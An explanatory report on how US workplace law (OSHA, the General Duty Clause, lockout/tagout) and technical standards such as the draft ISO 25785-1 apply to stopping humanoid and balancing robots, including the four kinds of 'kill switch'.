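# Humanoid robot regulation in the United States and what a kill-switch requirement would involve

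## Humanoid robots and the different things called a kill switch

A humanoid robot is a mobile robot with a roughly human body plan, usually two arms and either two legs or a wheeled base. Makers generally present humanoids as general-purpose robots that can do many different tasks, whereas a conventional industrial robot may only ever do one, such as spraying car bodies. The human shape is practical because doorways, shelves and tools already suit people. It also brings a heavy machine into the places where people stand, so much of humanoid regulation concerns how someone can stop one.

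At the end of 2026, the United States has no federal safety regulation specifically for humanoid robots, but general duties still apply. Employers must protect employees from serious hazards when using a humanoid, just as with a forklift or a press, and a maker whose robot injures someone can face a lawsuit. Neither duty specifies how the robot must stop. The popular term for a way to stop it, "kill switch", covers four different arrangements: a button that a person presses, a sensor that halts the machine automatically, a command sent over a network, and a government order to a company.

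### Humanoid robots and balancing robots

The word "humanoid" is hard to define precisely. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, considers whether a humanoid must have two legs, a head, or sensors in that head. Any strict test excludes machines that most people would call humanoid, while the loosest test (any human-like feature at all) includes too many machines to be useful. The study group gave up on a definition and recommended classifying all robots by their structure, behavior and use. A statute that applied to "humanoid robots" without further detail would have the same problem. It might miss a headless two-legged machine as heavy as a person and cover a talking shop mannequin.

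For safety, it is more useful to know what a robot does when its power goes off. When an industrial arm bolted to a factory floor loses power, brakes clamp its joints and it stays where it is. Prather and Keller call this a very conventional safe state for a fixed arm. A safe state is the condition a machine must reach after a stop so that it no longer endangers anyone.

A wheeled warehouse robot is not bolted to the floor, but it also stays upright when switched off. Engineers use the term "support polygon" for the shape formed by joining the outermost points where a machine touches the ground. A machine can stand without using its motors while its center of mass is above this polygon. The warehouse robot's wheels are set far enough apart to keep its center of mass there in ordinary use.

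A two-legged robot has a much smaller polygon, only the area under and between its feet, and it shrinks to a single sole whenever the robot lifts a foot. The motors constantly make small corrections to keep the robot upright, and when those are not enough, the robot takes a step to move the polygon back under its weight. Without power, the corrections stop and the robot is likely to topple or slump. Locking the joints does not solve the problem, since Prather and Keller advise treating any locked pose as unstable. The average humanoid in their survey is 163 centimeters tall and weighs 66 kilograms (145 pounds), so a falling robot can weigh about as much as an adult.

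A balancing robot is a robot that stays upright only while its motors and controller are working. Engineers also use the terms "dynamically stable" and "with actively controlled stability". A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to any industrial robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whatever its number of legs, wheels or arms. A committee was still reviewing the draft in June 2026.

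Humanoid robots overlap only partly with robots that need active balance to stay upright. A humanoid torso on a broad wheeled base can stand unaided with the power off, while a four-legged robot may need active balance. Most of the difficulties with stopping a humanoid come from its need to balance rather than its appearance.

### Where humanoids are in use

Humanoid robot shipments are rising quickly from a small base. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put worldwide shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Makers shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). By comparison, five million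 robots of all types work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

Few of the new humanoids do factory or warehouse work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research or the production of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, or about 4,000 machines combined. Shipments also overstate use. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog's review of the industry, cites an estimate that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, gave that estimate to Bloomberg in October. It is one executive's guess, but it is consistent with Counterpoint's split by application.

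Parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the third-quarter growth, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The ISO draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so even a finished version would not apply to many of the robots now entering service.

The best-documented site in the United States is a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. Digit, a two-legged robot from the Oregon company Agility Robotics, lifts plastic totes off wheeled mobile robots there and sets them on conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes by October 2026 and that GXO plans to start using it at two more American sites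 in early 2027. Agility's October slides, cited by Nexithon Technologies, list only three robots at GXO. GXO and Apptronik also plan to deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Household deployment is further behind. The robotics company 1X has taken pre-orders for a household humanoid, and its *NEO Home Robot* page lists the first deliveries for 2026. In the spring, Oitzman (2026), an editor at the trade publication *The Robot Report*, wrote that the first year's production had sold out within five days, but that the robots then being produced were going to the company's own research and home-testing programs.

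### Four kinds of kill switch

A two-legged humanoid might be carrying a loaded box down an aisle in a warehouse like GXO's. A worker in the aisle has crouched to pick up a label and has not seen the robot coming.

An emergency stop is a control that a person uses to halt a hazardous machine, typically a large red button on the robot, on a nearby post or on a handset. In this case, the worker could press it, or a colleague who sees what is about to happen could. Pressing it sends a signal, by wire or by short-range radio from a handset, to a circuit that halts the motors. Depending on the design, the robot loses power at once or first comes to a controlled halt. The choice matters for a balancing robot because a sudden loss of power can bring both the robot and the box down in the aisle. Prather and Keller describe a scale of possible responses. At the bottom, power to every component is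 cut immediately. Further up, the robot curls up to endanger less space. At the top, the robot always moves so that a collapse would miss anyone nearby.

Humanoid robots have not always had even an emergency stop button. At the Automate trade show in 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained that the industry lacked "that easy big red button e-stop capability" (Tech Briefs, 2025).

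A stop button works only if someone notices the danger and is close enough to press it. A protective stop is automatic. It is triggered by a safety sensor, such as a laser scanner on the robot or a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening. When a worker comes within a set distance or breaks a beam, the sensor signals a safety controller, which stops the robot. The robot may stay powered and upright, still holding its load, and in many designs it can resume work once the way is clear.

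Wheeled mobile robots already rely on this type of stop, but it works poorly for humanoids. Wise explained in Tech Briefs that wheeled robots stay safe by keeping away from things, while a humanoid is valuable because it goes out and touches them. A humanoid that halted whenever anything came close could never pick up a box, so its sensors have to distinguish a worker from a box reliably enough for a person's safety to depend on them. Wise said in 2025 that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people as long as the two are not handling the same object. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) presents the company's next model as designed to do this, but that is the maker's description, and the robot has not yet been proven in service. Nexithon Technologies counts about ten built so far, with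 general sale planned for the end of 2027.

Remote disable means stopping or locking a robot over a network. A supervisor in the warehouse's control room might trigger it, or an employee of the manufacturer in another part of the country. The command travels over Wi-Fi or a mobile network to software on the robot, which halts it and may block a restart until an authorized person clears the lock. Many humanoids already have this kind of connection. Agility supplies fleet-management software with Digit, and 1X lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G among NEO's features. A connection alone does not guarantee a safe stop, because the robot also needs a way to stay upright or lower itself gently once the command arrives.

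In the aisle, a remote command would help only if someone were watching and the network responded within a second or so. Its main advantage is that one command could immobilize a stolen robot across town, or a thousand robots that share a software fault. An intruder who gained control of the channel could reach the same robots, and Prather and Keller list malicious control among the risks of networked humanoids.

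In an ordered shutdown, a government directs a company to stop its robots. The order is a legal document that the company's staff must act on, either by disabling the robots remotely or by telling customers to switch them off by hand. It would come too late to protect the crouching worker, but it could matter the following week if investigators found that the robot had walked on because of a fault common to every unit of that model. The order might then halt a whole fleet, including robots that had never come near anyone. How quickly the robots stopped would depend on the technical means available, since someone has to walk up to each robot that has no network connection.

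A law that required "a kill switch" without defining the term could therefore mean a part costing a few dollars, a certified sensing system, a permanent link to the maker, or a new power for a regulator. A robot could have any one of these without the others.

### The kinds of rule

If the robot hits the worker, several kinds of American rules could affect what happens next. They differ in who writes them and how binding they are.

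A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as Congress, a state legislature or a city council, whose statutes are called ordinances. The main federal statute for this accident is the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Its General Duty Clause requires employers to remove recognized serious hazards even where no specific rule exists.

Statutes often let an agency write regulations, which have the force of law and are far more detailed. For workplaces, that agency is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to its *Robotics* page, OSHA has no specific standards for the robotics industry. The page lists general standards that can apply, including those on machine guarding and on "lockout/tagout", the practice of cutting a machine off from its energy sources before servicing it. To cite the warehouse's owner, OSHA would need either an applicable regulation or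 the General Duty Clause, as the trade magazine Control Design explained in 2016.

Guidance is an agency's published advice on how to comply. It creates no new duties, but it shows employers what the agency considers good practice. The robot chapter of OSHA's Technical Manual, for instance, covers risk assessment and collaborative robots and refers readers to standards from ISO and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

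Those are consensus standards, technical documents written by committees of industry and other experts. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. For example, a warehouse company can require a supplier to follow an ISO standard by writing it into the purchase contract. OSHA also calls its own regulations "standards," but those are legally binding.

Workers' compensation laws generally prevent employees from suing their own employer over an accident, so a worker injured by a robot would more likely sue its maker, claiming that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate. Published standards often serve as evidence in such cases of what a careful maker would have done. A verdict comes after the injury, but the prospect of one gives a maker a financial reason to fit a working stop before any regulator demands it.

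## What workplace safety law requires of employers

OSHA regulates robots as it does most machines, through the employer whose staff work near them. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires every employer to comply with OSHA's standards and with the Act's General Duty Clause. Both requirements cover humanoid robots as soon as a warehouse brings them in.

OSHA inspectors can use the General Duty Clause only where no standard covers the hazard, according to the *Field Operations Manual*, the agency's instructions to them. OSHA has no standard for robots, so inspectors would first check its general rules on machinery, electrical equipment, noise, protective gear and floors. Sometimes a standard covers only some of a machine's dangers. OSHA's forklift standard, for example, has no rule on seat belts, so the agency can use the General Duty Clause against an employer who lets drivers ignore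 the belts on trucks that can tip over. It may also have to use the clause for a humanoid that topples onto a bystander.

OSHA can cite an employer for a hazard even if no one has been injured. Inspectors need evidence that employees were exposed to the hazard within the past six months, and showing that employees could have come near it while working or on the way to a break can be enough. An injury does not prove a violation, because a citation has to describe a hazard that existed before the accident.

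### What OSHA must prove under the General Duty Clause

Courts and the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, the independent body that hears employers' challenges to citations, require OSHA to show four things: the employer exposed its own employees to a hazard, the hazard was recognized, it was causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and there was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

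Under the General Duty Clause, the hazard has to be a dangerous condition or practice, not the lack of a particular remedy. In OSHA's example, workers' sanding throws sparks near magnesium dust. The hazard is the sparks near the dust, and missing ventilation is only one thing the employer might fix. Similarly, OSHA could cite a warehouse because a walking robot might strike or fall on employees, but not simply because the robot has no emergency stop. The employer could add a stop button, put up a fence, slow the robot or move it to an empty aisle. The clause leaves that choice to the employer, so it cannot serve as a kill-switch requirement.

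It is harder to prove that a hazard is recognized when the machine is a new kind. OSHA can show that the employer knew of the hazard, using internal memos, safety rules, staff complaints or near misses that managers had heard about. Or it can show that the employer's industry knew, using manufacturers' warnings, expert statements or precautions that similar companies take. Knowledge in a different industry is generally not enough, so OSHA might struggle to rely on what robot engineers know if warehouse operators don't know it too. A consensus standard can establish recognition if the relevant industry helped draft it. Otherwise, it is normally only supporting evidence.

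A humanoid's manual may be the simplest evidence that a hazard was recognized. If the maker warns customers to keep people away from the robot while it is powered, an employer that sends it down a busy aisle can hardly argue that nobody knew of the danger.

Serious harm should be the easiest element to prove. It depends on how severe an accident would be, regardless of how likely it is, and OSHA counts fractures, concussions and crushing injuries as serious physical harm. A robot as heavy as an adult could easily break a bone by falling on someone.

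The fourth element, a feasible remedy, could be difficult to prove for a balancing robot. OSHA must show that the remedy is feasible, according to Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause*. The remedy must also reduce the hazard significantly more than the employer's existing precautions do. An emergency stop that cuts the power might not meet that requirement, because it can make the robot fall. A separate work zone is easier to defend as a remedy, but it gives up much of the advantage of a robot that can work where people do.

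General Duty Clause violations make up a small share of OSHA's citations, partly because of this four-part test, as Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* explains. When the evidence falls short, the head of the local OSHA office can still send the employer a hazard alert letter, which describes the danger and suggests corrections but imposes no penalty.

### Machine guarding

The machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212 (eCFR, *General requirements for all machines*), applies to machines in general. It requires employers to protect operators and other employees nearby from hazards such as rotating parts, flying chips and "nip points", where moving parts can draw in a finger. If the "point of operation", the area where a machine works on the material, could injure someone, a guard must keep every part of the operator's body out of the danger zone while the machine is running. Guards should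 be attached to the machine where possible.

An employer can usually satisfy this rule for a welding arm by putting a fence around it. A humanoid has no fixed danger zone. When Digit carries a tote across a warehouse, the place where its hands grip the tote moves with it. Lifting a tote also may not count as working on a material.

Parts of the guarding rule still fit humanoid robots. Covers over the joints can keep fingers out, and the rule's list of acceptable methods includes "electronic safety devices", which could include a scanner that triggers a protective stop. It is less clear whether the rule covers a collision with the whole robot. Its examples mostly concern a machine's working parts, whereas a person struck by a walking robot is much like a pedestrian hit by a forklift. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the robot chapter of its Technical Manual,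 similarly compares mobile robots to vehicles. If the local OSHA office doubted that the guarding rule applied, it would consult the agency's regional office and lawyers, and might then use the General Duty Clause.

### Why an emergency stop is not a lockout

Lockout/tagout protects people who repair machines from an unexpected restart. The rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, sets out a fixed sequence in OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*:

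1. The technician shuts the machine down in an orderly way.
2. The technician operates a device that physically blocks the energy, such as a disconnect switch.
3. A lock holds that device in the off position. A warning tag can replace the lock if the device cannot take one, or if the employer can show that a tag protects people equally well.
4. The technician releases or restrains any stored energy.
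5. The technician checks that the machine really has no power before starting work.

Pressing an emergency stop does not complete the second step. The rule excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices from its definition of an energy isolating device, and J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* confirms that an emergency stop is not normally enough. A stop button typically interrupts a control circuit but leaves the energy source connected, so a fault or a colleague could restart the machine. In one accident OSHA describes, a robot arm struck a maintenance worker's hand after a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch. Disabling a robot remotely has the same weakness, because a software command can leave the battery connected and a second command can reverse the first.

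The rule does not apply to work on plug-in equipment if unplugging it removes the danger and the technician keeps control of the plug. A humanoid's battery also rules out this exception, because the robot still has power after it is unplugged from its charger. The technician would instead have to remove the battery or open a switch that disconnects it. On newly installed machines, energy isolating devices must be able to accept a lock, so a buyer has reason to ask about the lock before signing a contract.

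The rule also requires that the shutdown create no additional hazards and that the technician deal with stored energy, which includes the energy of a heavy body held above the floor. For a two-legged robot, this means sitting it down or hanging it from a stand before disconnecting the battery.

The lockout rule is harder to apply when a robot breaks down in the middle of its work, because it covers servicing and maintenance but generally excludes normal production. It applies to clearing a jam during production if the worker has to bypass a safety device or reach into the danger zone, except for minor, routine tasks with other effective protection. If Digit freezes in an aisle with a tote wedged between its arms, a worker may need to lock out the robot before reaching in to pull the tote free. Locking it out requires training, a lock and access to the battery.

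Employers must also instruct everyone who works in an area where lockout may take place. That might mean the people in one corner of a factory for a press, but it could mean the entire warehouse staff for a robot that can break down anywhere.

### OSHA's guidance for inspectors

OSHA's Technical Manual gives inspectors background on robots, but it does not fill the gaps in these rules. The robot chapter dates from September 2021, according to OSHA's robotics pages. *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, by the law firm Orr & Reno, describes the chapter as an educational tool for OSHA staff and "not a rule".

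The chapter focuses mainly on industrial arms. It describes four common arm structures and adds a category for industrial mobile robots, which it defines by their ability to navigate and transport things. Its main technical reference is the 2012 edition of R15.06, the American standard for industrial robots. For robots the chapter does not cover, OSHA advises inspectors to consult their area, regional or national office, and offers help from a technical team in Salt Lake City.

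The checklist still shows an employer with a humanoid what an inspector is likely to ask for. It begins with the risk assessment, a written list of each task, its hazards and the measures that reduce them. Identical robots need separate assessments if they work in different places, because one might stand beside a wall and another beside a walkway. That advice is hard to apply to a robot that passes both in a single trip. Inspectors also review emergency-stop requirements, staff training and whether anyone has disabled a safeguard. The training should include people who only pass through the robot's area, such as cleaners.

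The chapter also describes an industry method that assigns most of the safeguarding to the robot's maker and to the integrator, the company that fits it into a workplace. The employer then adds training, procedures and protective gear. But legally, the employer answers to OSHA even when it had no part in the robot's design. OSHA therefore advises employers to require compliance with the technical standards in their contracts and to verify it before the robot starts work.

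### Who is responsible when a leased robot injures someone

Suppose the robot in the warehouse aisle from the previous section walks into the crouching worker and falls, breaking the worker's leg. The warehouse company leases the robot from its maker. A staffing firm pays the worker, but the warehouse's supervisors decide what the worker does each day.

If the worker is admitted to a hospital, the employer has to report the injury to OSHA within 24 hours. The inspector then has to establish who the employer is. OSHA gives the most weight to who controls how the work is done, and who pays the wages is not decisive. The warehouse company directs the worker, so it is the most likely target of enforcement.

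The inspector next asks what the worker and the robot were doing. If the robot was walking its usual route, the inspector would consider the guarding rule and then probably the General Duty Clause. If the worker had crouched to free something caught in the robot's foot, the lockout rule might apply instead. In either case, OSHA would need to show that the company knew of the danger or could have known with reasonable diligence. Evidence of an earlier near miss, or that nobody had trained staff to work near the robot, would help OSHA show this.

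OSHA might cite the staffing firm as well. More than one employer can be responsible when a hazard violates a standard, such as the lockout rule. But the General Duty Clause protects only the cited employer's own employees, so to use it OSHA would have to show that the staffing firm was also the worker's employer. The local office would normally seek legal advice on that point.

OSHA would not normally cite the robot's maker under the General Duty Clause, even for a bad design, unless the maker's own employees were exposed to the hazard, such as a technician it had stationed in the warehouse. Chemical manufacturers, by contrast, must classify the dangers of their products, and OSHA can cite them for failing to do so even if none of their own workers are exposed. OSHA has no equivalent standard for robot makers, so the injured worker's main recourse against the maker is a lawsuit.

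The size of the penalty depends mostly on what the employer knew and whether OSHA had cited it before. *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026) lists the current amounts, which are the same as in 2025 because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the inflation figure used to set the annual increase.

| Violation | Penalty for each violation | How it might arise here |
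|---|---|---|
| Serious | $1,085 to $16,550 | The company could have known that the robot endangered staff |
| Repeat | $4,256 to $165,514 | OSHA had cited the company for a similar hazard, generally within five years |
| Willful | $11,823 to $165,514 | Managers knew about earlier near misses and did nothing |
| Failure to abate | Up to $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days | The company left the hazard in place after OSHA's deadline |

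OSHA bases the starting penalty for a serious violation on the severity of the likely injury and the probability of an accident. A high-severity violation starts at the maximum of $16,550 if an accident is more likely and at $11,823 if it is less likely. OSHA can then reduce the penalty by up to 70% for a company with 25 or fewer employees. Settlements often lower the amount further. A large logistics company could easily pay even the maximum for one serious violation.

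A repeat violation could matter more to such a company. The earlier citation can come from a different site, so a company cited for a hazard in one warehouse could face a penalty ten times as large for the same hazard in another state.

OSHA used several of these powers after a death at Ajin USA, a car-parts maker in Alabama. In June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker, entered a robot station with colleagues to clear a fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. That December, OSHA proposed about $2.5 million in penalties against Ajin and two staffing agencies that supplied workers. It cited Ajin for willful violations, including failing to follow lockout procedures and to guard machinery properly. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over the lockout failure.

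A comparable death involving a humanoid might not lead to the same charge. The Act makes it a crime to cause an employee's death by willfully violating a standard, but OSHA cannot base a criminal case on the General Duty Clause. If a humanoid killed an employee in a way that no existing standard covered, OSHA could still propose a civil penalty but could not recommend prosecution under the Act's criminal provision.

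### States with their own plans

Federal OSHA does not enforce these rules everywhere. According to OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)*, there are 29 State Plans, which are workplace safety programs that states or territories run with OSHA's approval. Most cover both private companies and public employers, but several cover only state and local government workers. Georgia has no State Plan, so federal OSHA regulates safety at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch. A state agency would regulate a similar warehouse in Oregon or Washington.

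A State Plan must be at least as effective as the federal program, and it can be stricter. A state with its own plan could therefore adopt a workplace standard for humanoids, including detailed requirements for stopping them, before federal OSHA did. The plan's maximum penalties must also be at least as effective as the federal ones and can be stricter. Hawaii's law, for instance, ties the state's penalties to the federal amounts, according to HIOSH's *No Adjustment for 2026 Civil Penalties*.

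Divided enforcement can also help a company that operates in several states. Federal OSHA cannot base a repeat violation on a State Plan's citation, so a company cited over a robot in Oregon would not face the higher penalty for repeat violations if federal OSHA later cited it for the first time in Georgia.

### The NIOSH request on humanoid robots

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) took the first federal step specifically on humanoids at work. The agency studies workplace hazards and recommends ways to prevent them, but it does not inspect employers or issue OSHA's standards. Its Center for Occupational Robotics Research, founded in September 2017, had already asked the public about robot research in general in *Request for Information about Occupational Robotics Research Prioritization* (2018).

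On November 23, 2026, the center published a new request for information in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. NIOSH will accept comments until February 22, 2027. The notice contains eight questions and proposes no rule, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). NIOSH asks which tasks humanoids could do, how their risks and benefits compare with those of other robots, and how they might affect workers' trust and workload. It also asks which hazards and safety controls deserve priority and how to test a humanoid's safety under realistic working conditions.

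Government research on humanoid robots could affect enforcement even without a new rule. OSHA can use government studies as evidence that a hazard is recognized, provided the employer or its industry knows of them and accepts their validity. If NIOSH published research on falling humanoids and warehouse operators came to rely on it, a warehouse company would find it harder to argue that its industry had not recognized the danger. Research that identified a reliable way to stop a humanoid safely could also help OSHA prove that a remedy was feasible.

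## The technical standards for robots and their gap for balancing machines

OSHA holds employers responsible for a robot's hazards but leaves most of the engineering detail to consensus standards, such as how reliable a stop circuit should be and how far a fence should stand from a machine. These standards were written mostly for machines that stay upright when the power goes off. No finished standard explains how a robot that balances on two legs should stop safely. An ISO group is drafting one on a timetable that ends in about mid-2028.

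### Who writes the standards

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. Its Technical Committee 299 is responsible for robotics and divides the work among groups of experts. Working Group 12 handles the safety of balancing industrial robots, and Working Group 14 handles industrial mobile robots in general. Experts from robot makers, suppliers and other organizations write the standards, and the national bodies vote on them.

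ANSI represents the United States in ISO. It accredits other organizations to write standards rather than writing them itself. For industrial robots, that organization is the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade association formerly named the Robotic Industries Association. Its members include manufacturers, component suppliers, research groups and companies that use automation. A3 can adopt an ISO standard as an American one or write its own. UL Standards & Engagement writes product safety standards, ASTM International specializes in test methods, and IEEE also has standards projects on robots.

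Anyone who wants to read a finished standard usually has to buy it. Prices for the current American standard for industrial robots start at $655, according to Gear Technology's *A3 Announces American National Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. A3 (2026) charges $165 for a 77-page standard for companies that use mobile robots. Robot makers can easily afford these prices, but a warehouse worker is unlikely to pay them to find out how a nearby robot should behave.

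### How a voluntary standard gains force

Under the General Duty Clause, OSHA can use a consensus standard to help prove that a hazard is recognized and, if the standard describes a remedy, that fixing the hazard is feasible.

If a purchase contract names a standard, the buyer might refuse to accept a robot until the maker shows that it complies, and could sue if the maker's evidence turned out to be wrong. But balancing robots have no standard of their own, so the buyer first has to decide which one to name. These robots have to rely on parts of several other standards, and Prather and Keller warn against choosing requirements "à la carte". A stopping distance for a wheeled robot, for example, assumes that the robot will still be upright after it stops.

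Certification is another route. OSHA's electrical rules generally require employers to use approved equipment, which often means equipment certified by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that OSHA has authorized to test products against particular standards. The laboratory tests a sample, allows the maker to put a certification mark on the product and then inspects the factory from time to time. The mark applies only to the hazards covered by the standard, so a laboratory could approve a humanoid's battery and charger under an electrical standard without checking whether the robot falls over when someone presses the stop button.

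In a lawsuit, a standard can help the maker as well as the injured worker, since a maker that followed it can argue that its design was reasonable. Compliance does not normally settle the case, because a jury can decide that a whole industry's practice was too lax. If no standard covers the hazard, the two sides rely more on expert witnesses.

### What the existing standards cover

A standard's scope, usually its opening section, defines which machines and places it applies to. The current scopes are a poor fit for walking industrial robots such as Digit, the two-legged robot that carries totes in GXO's Georgia warehouse.

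| Standard | Subject | Fit for a two-legged warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025, adopted as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Covers hazards of the arms but not of walking |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots | Can apply, but its stability tests consider only the load |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes balancing robots |
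| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Does not cover industrial sites |
| UL 3300 | Service and consumer robots | Does not cover industrial robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing industrial mobile robots | Would apply, but is unfinished |

**ISO 10218** is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper and any fence. The American version, R15.06-2025, adopts both parts, according to A3, and replaces the 2012 edition that OSHA's Technical Manual still uses. According to ANSI, the revision adds cybersecurity and is more explicit about functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. Only the American standard has a third part, which is for companies that use robots. ISO's standards set no requirements for users, so experts from the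 United States and Canada wrote Part 3, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*.

Much of ISO 10218 seems relevant to Digit, which has arms and works in a warehouse. But ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, according to *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice of a proposed new standard from the British standards body BSI. A related ISO report on grippers advises that a loss of power should not cause unexpected motion or drop the load. A walking robot that loses power and falls may do both.

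ISO 10218 also has two methods for letting people work near an arm without a fence, and neither transfers easily to a humanoid. In the first, the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches. Prather and Keller point out that a balancing robot needs extra space in case it falls, and give the example of a zone whose radius equals the robot's height, adjusted for its speed and direction. Before that adjustment, the zone for a humanoid of average height would be more than three meters across. In the second method, the robot may touch people, but limits on its force and pressure keep the contact from hurting them. Those limits come from work on single arms, and according to Prather and Keller, nobody yet knows the equivalent limits for a humanoid.

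**R15.08**, an American standard for industrial mobile robots, comes closest to covering Digit. Its definition of "industrial" includes warehouses, laboratories and distribution centers. ANSI describes three parts: Part 1 is for the maker, Part 2 is for whoever sets up a robot or fleet at a particular site, and Part 3, new in 2026, is for the company that uses the robots. The standard is mainly for places where people are trained to work around the robots.

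Prather and Keller found that R15.08-1 was the only safety standard whose scope did not exclude balancing robots. It does not specify how a robot must move, so a legged robot with arms could count as a "Type C" machine, the category for a mobile base with a manipulator. The standard requires the robot to stay stable while traveling, but its tests cover only loads that are too heavy or stick out too far. A robot could pass them with a full tote and still fall when its foot slips or its battery fails. A3 reaffirmed R15.08-1 in 2026 with no technical changes, so this weakness remains.

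ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as automated forklifts and pallet carriers. Digit does similar work to some of these machines, but the standard excludes robots that need active control to stay balanced. B56.5, an American standard for automated trucks, covers stability in motion and accounts for the vehicle's inertia, but not for a machine that changes its base of support with every step. It also makes the user responsible for keeping the load stable.

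ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, requires makers to minimize the risk of overturning or falling because of a failure or foreseeable misuse, and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. According to BSI's notice, the standard does not cover robots in industrial environments, so it would not apply to Digit at GXO.

ISO is revising this standard, which dates from 2014. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports criticism of the proposed revision from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute. The revision covers hazards, risk assessment and different situations of use, but Lee objects that it sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Enforcement would fall to governments, because ISO has no power to enforce its standards. The missing limits and tests are a more serious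 problem, because each maker would have to decide for itself how stable a household robot needs to be.

**UL 3300** covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including consumer robots. OSHA has added it to the standards that recognized laboratories can use for certification, so a reception robot in an office lobby could carry a certification mark even though OSHA has no robot standard. UL 3300 does not cover industrial robots, so it does not apply to Digit either.

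The scopes of these standards depend on both where a robot works and how it is built. A humanoid that carried boxes from a stockroom into a shop full of customers could move from an industrial standard to a service standard at the door, even though it would be just as likely to fall over in either room.

### ISO 25785-1, the draft for balancing robots

ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill the gap on industrial sites. It was proposed because balancing robots were already at work and ISO had no safety standard for them, published or in development, according to BSI's notice of the original proposal.

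The draft covers balancing robots that travel over ground that may vary in height, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. According to ISO, it deals with all significant hazards during intended use and during misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. This first part concerns the robot itself, and ISO plans to develop a separate second part on how an integrator sets the robot up for a particular job.

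The standard excludes robots that people ride or wear, road vehicles, floor-cleaning robots, and robots that fly or work in water. It also excludes any robot whose speed and direction an operator entirely controls. It would therefore not apply to a humanoid steered entirely by remote control, for instance to collect training data, although such a robot could fall just as hard as one that walked by itself.

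The draft also excludes hazards related to freezers, explosive dust, underground work, and dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. A maker that wanted to sell humanoids to a frozen-food warehouse would have to assess the hazards of the cold separately.

Working Group 12 is writing the text. The component supplier Novanta, a member of the group, describes the process in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). Manufacturers, safety engineers and other technical experts debate the wording at meetings that last several days, and smaller groups work on proposals between meetings. A meeting in Barcelona drew 40 to 50 experts, according to Werner's *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*.

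The comment period on a working draft closed on June 21, 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a catalog entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). The latest known stage, reached by June 2026, is 30.20, ISO's code for the start of consultation on a committee draft. The committee still has to agree on the text, which then goes through a wider round of comments and voting across ISO before final approval and publication. Novanta's three-year timeline starts in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028 if nothing delays it.

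The draft standard's requirements, including any time limits, force limits or tests for a fall, are not public. ISO's summary contains nothing about emergency stops, the position a robot should take after a stop, or how it should fall. It does define the robots by what can happen without power, so falling is presumably among the "significant hazards" the draft covers. According to Novanta, the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. The finished standard might therefore require a robot to reach a safe state without specifying whether it should sit, kneel or hold still.

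A European version has been under way since January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, an entry from the German standards institute DIN. *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026*, an entry in the Serbian catalog from ISS, links this version to the EU's Machinery Regulation. In the United States, A3 could adopt the finished standard as it adopted ISO 10218, but compliance would still be voluntary.

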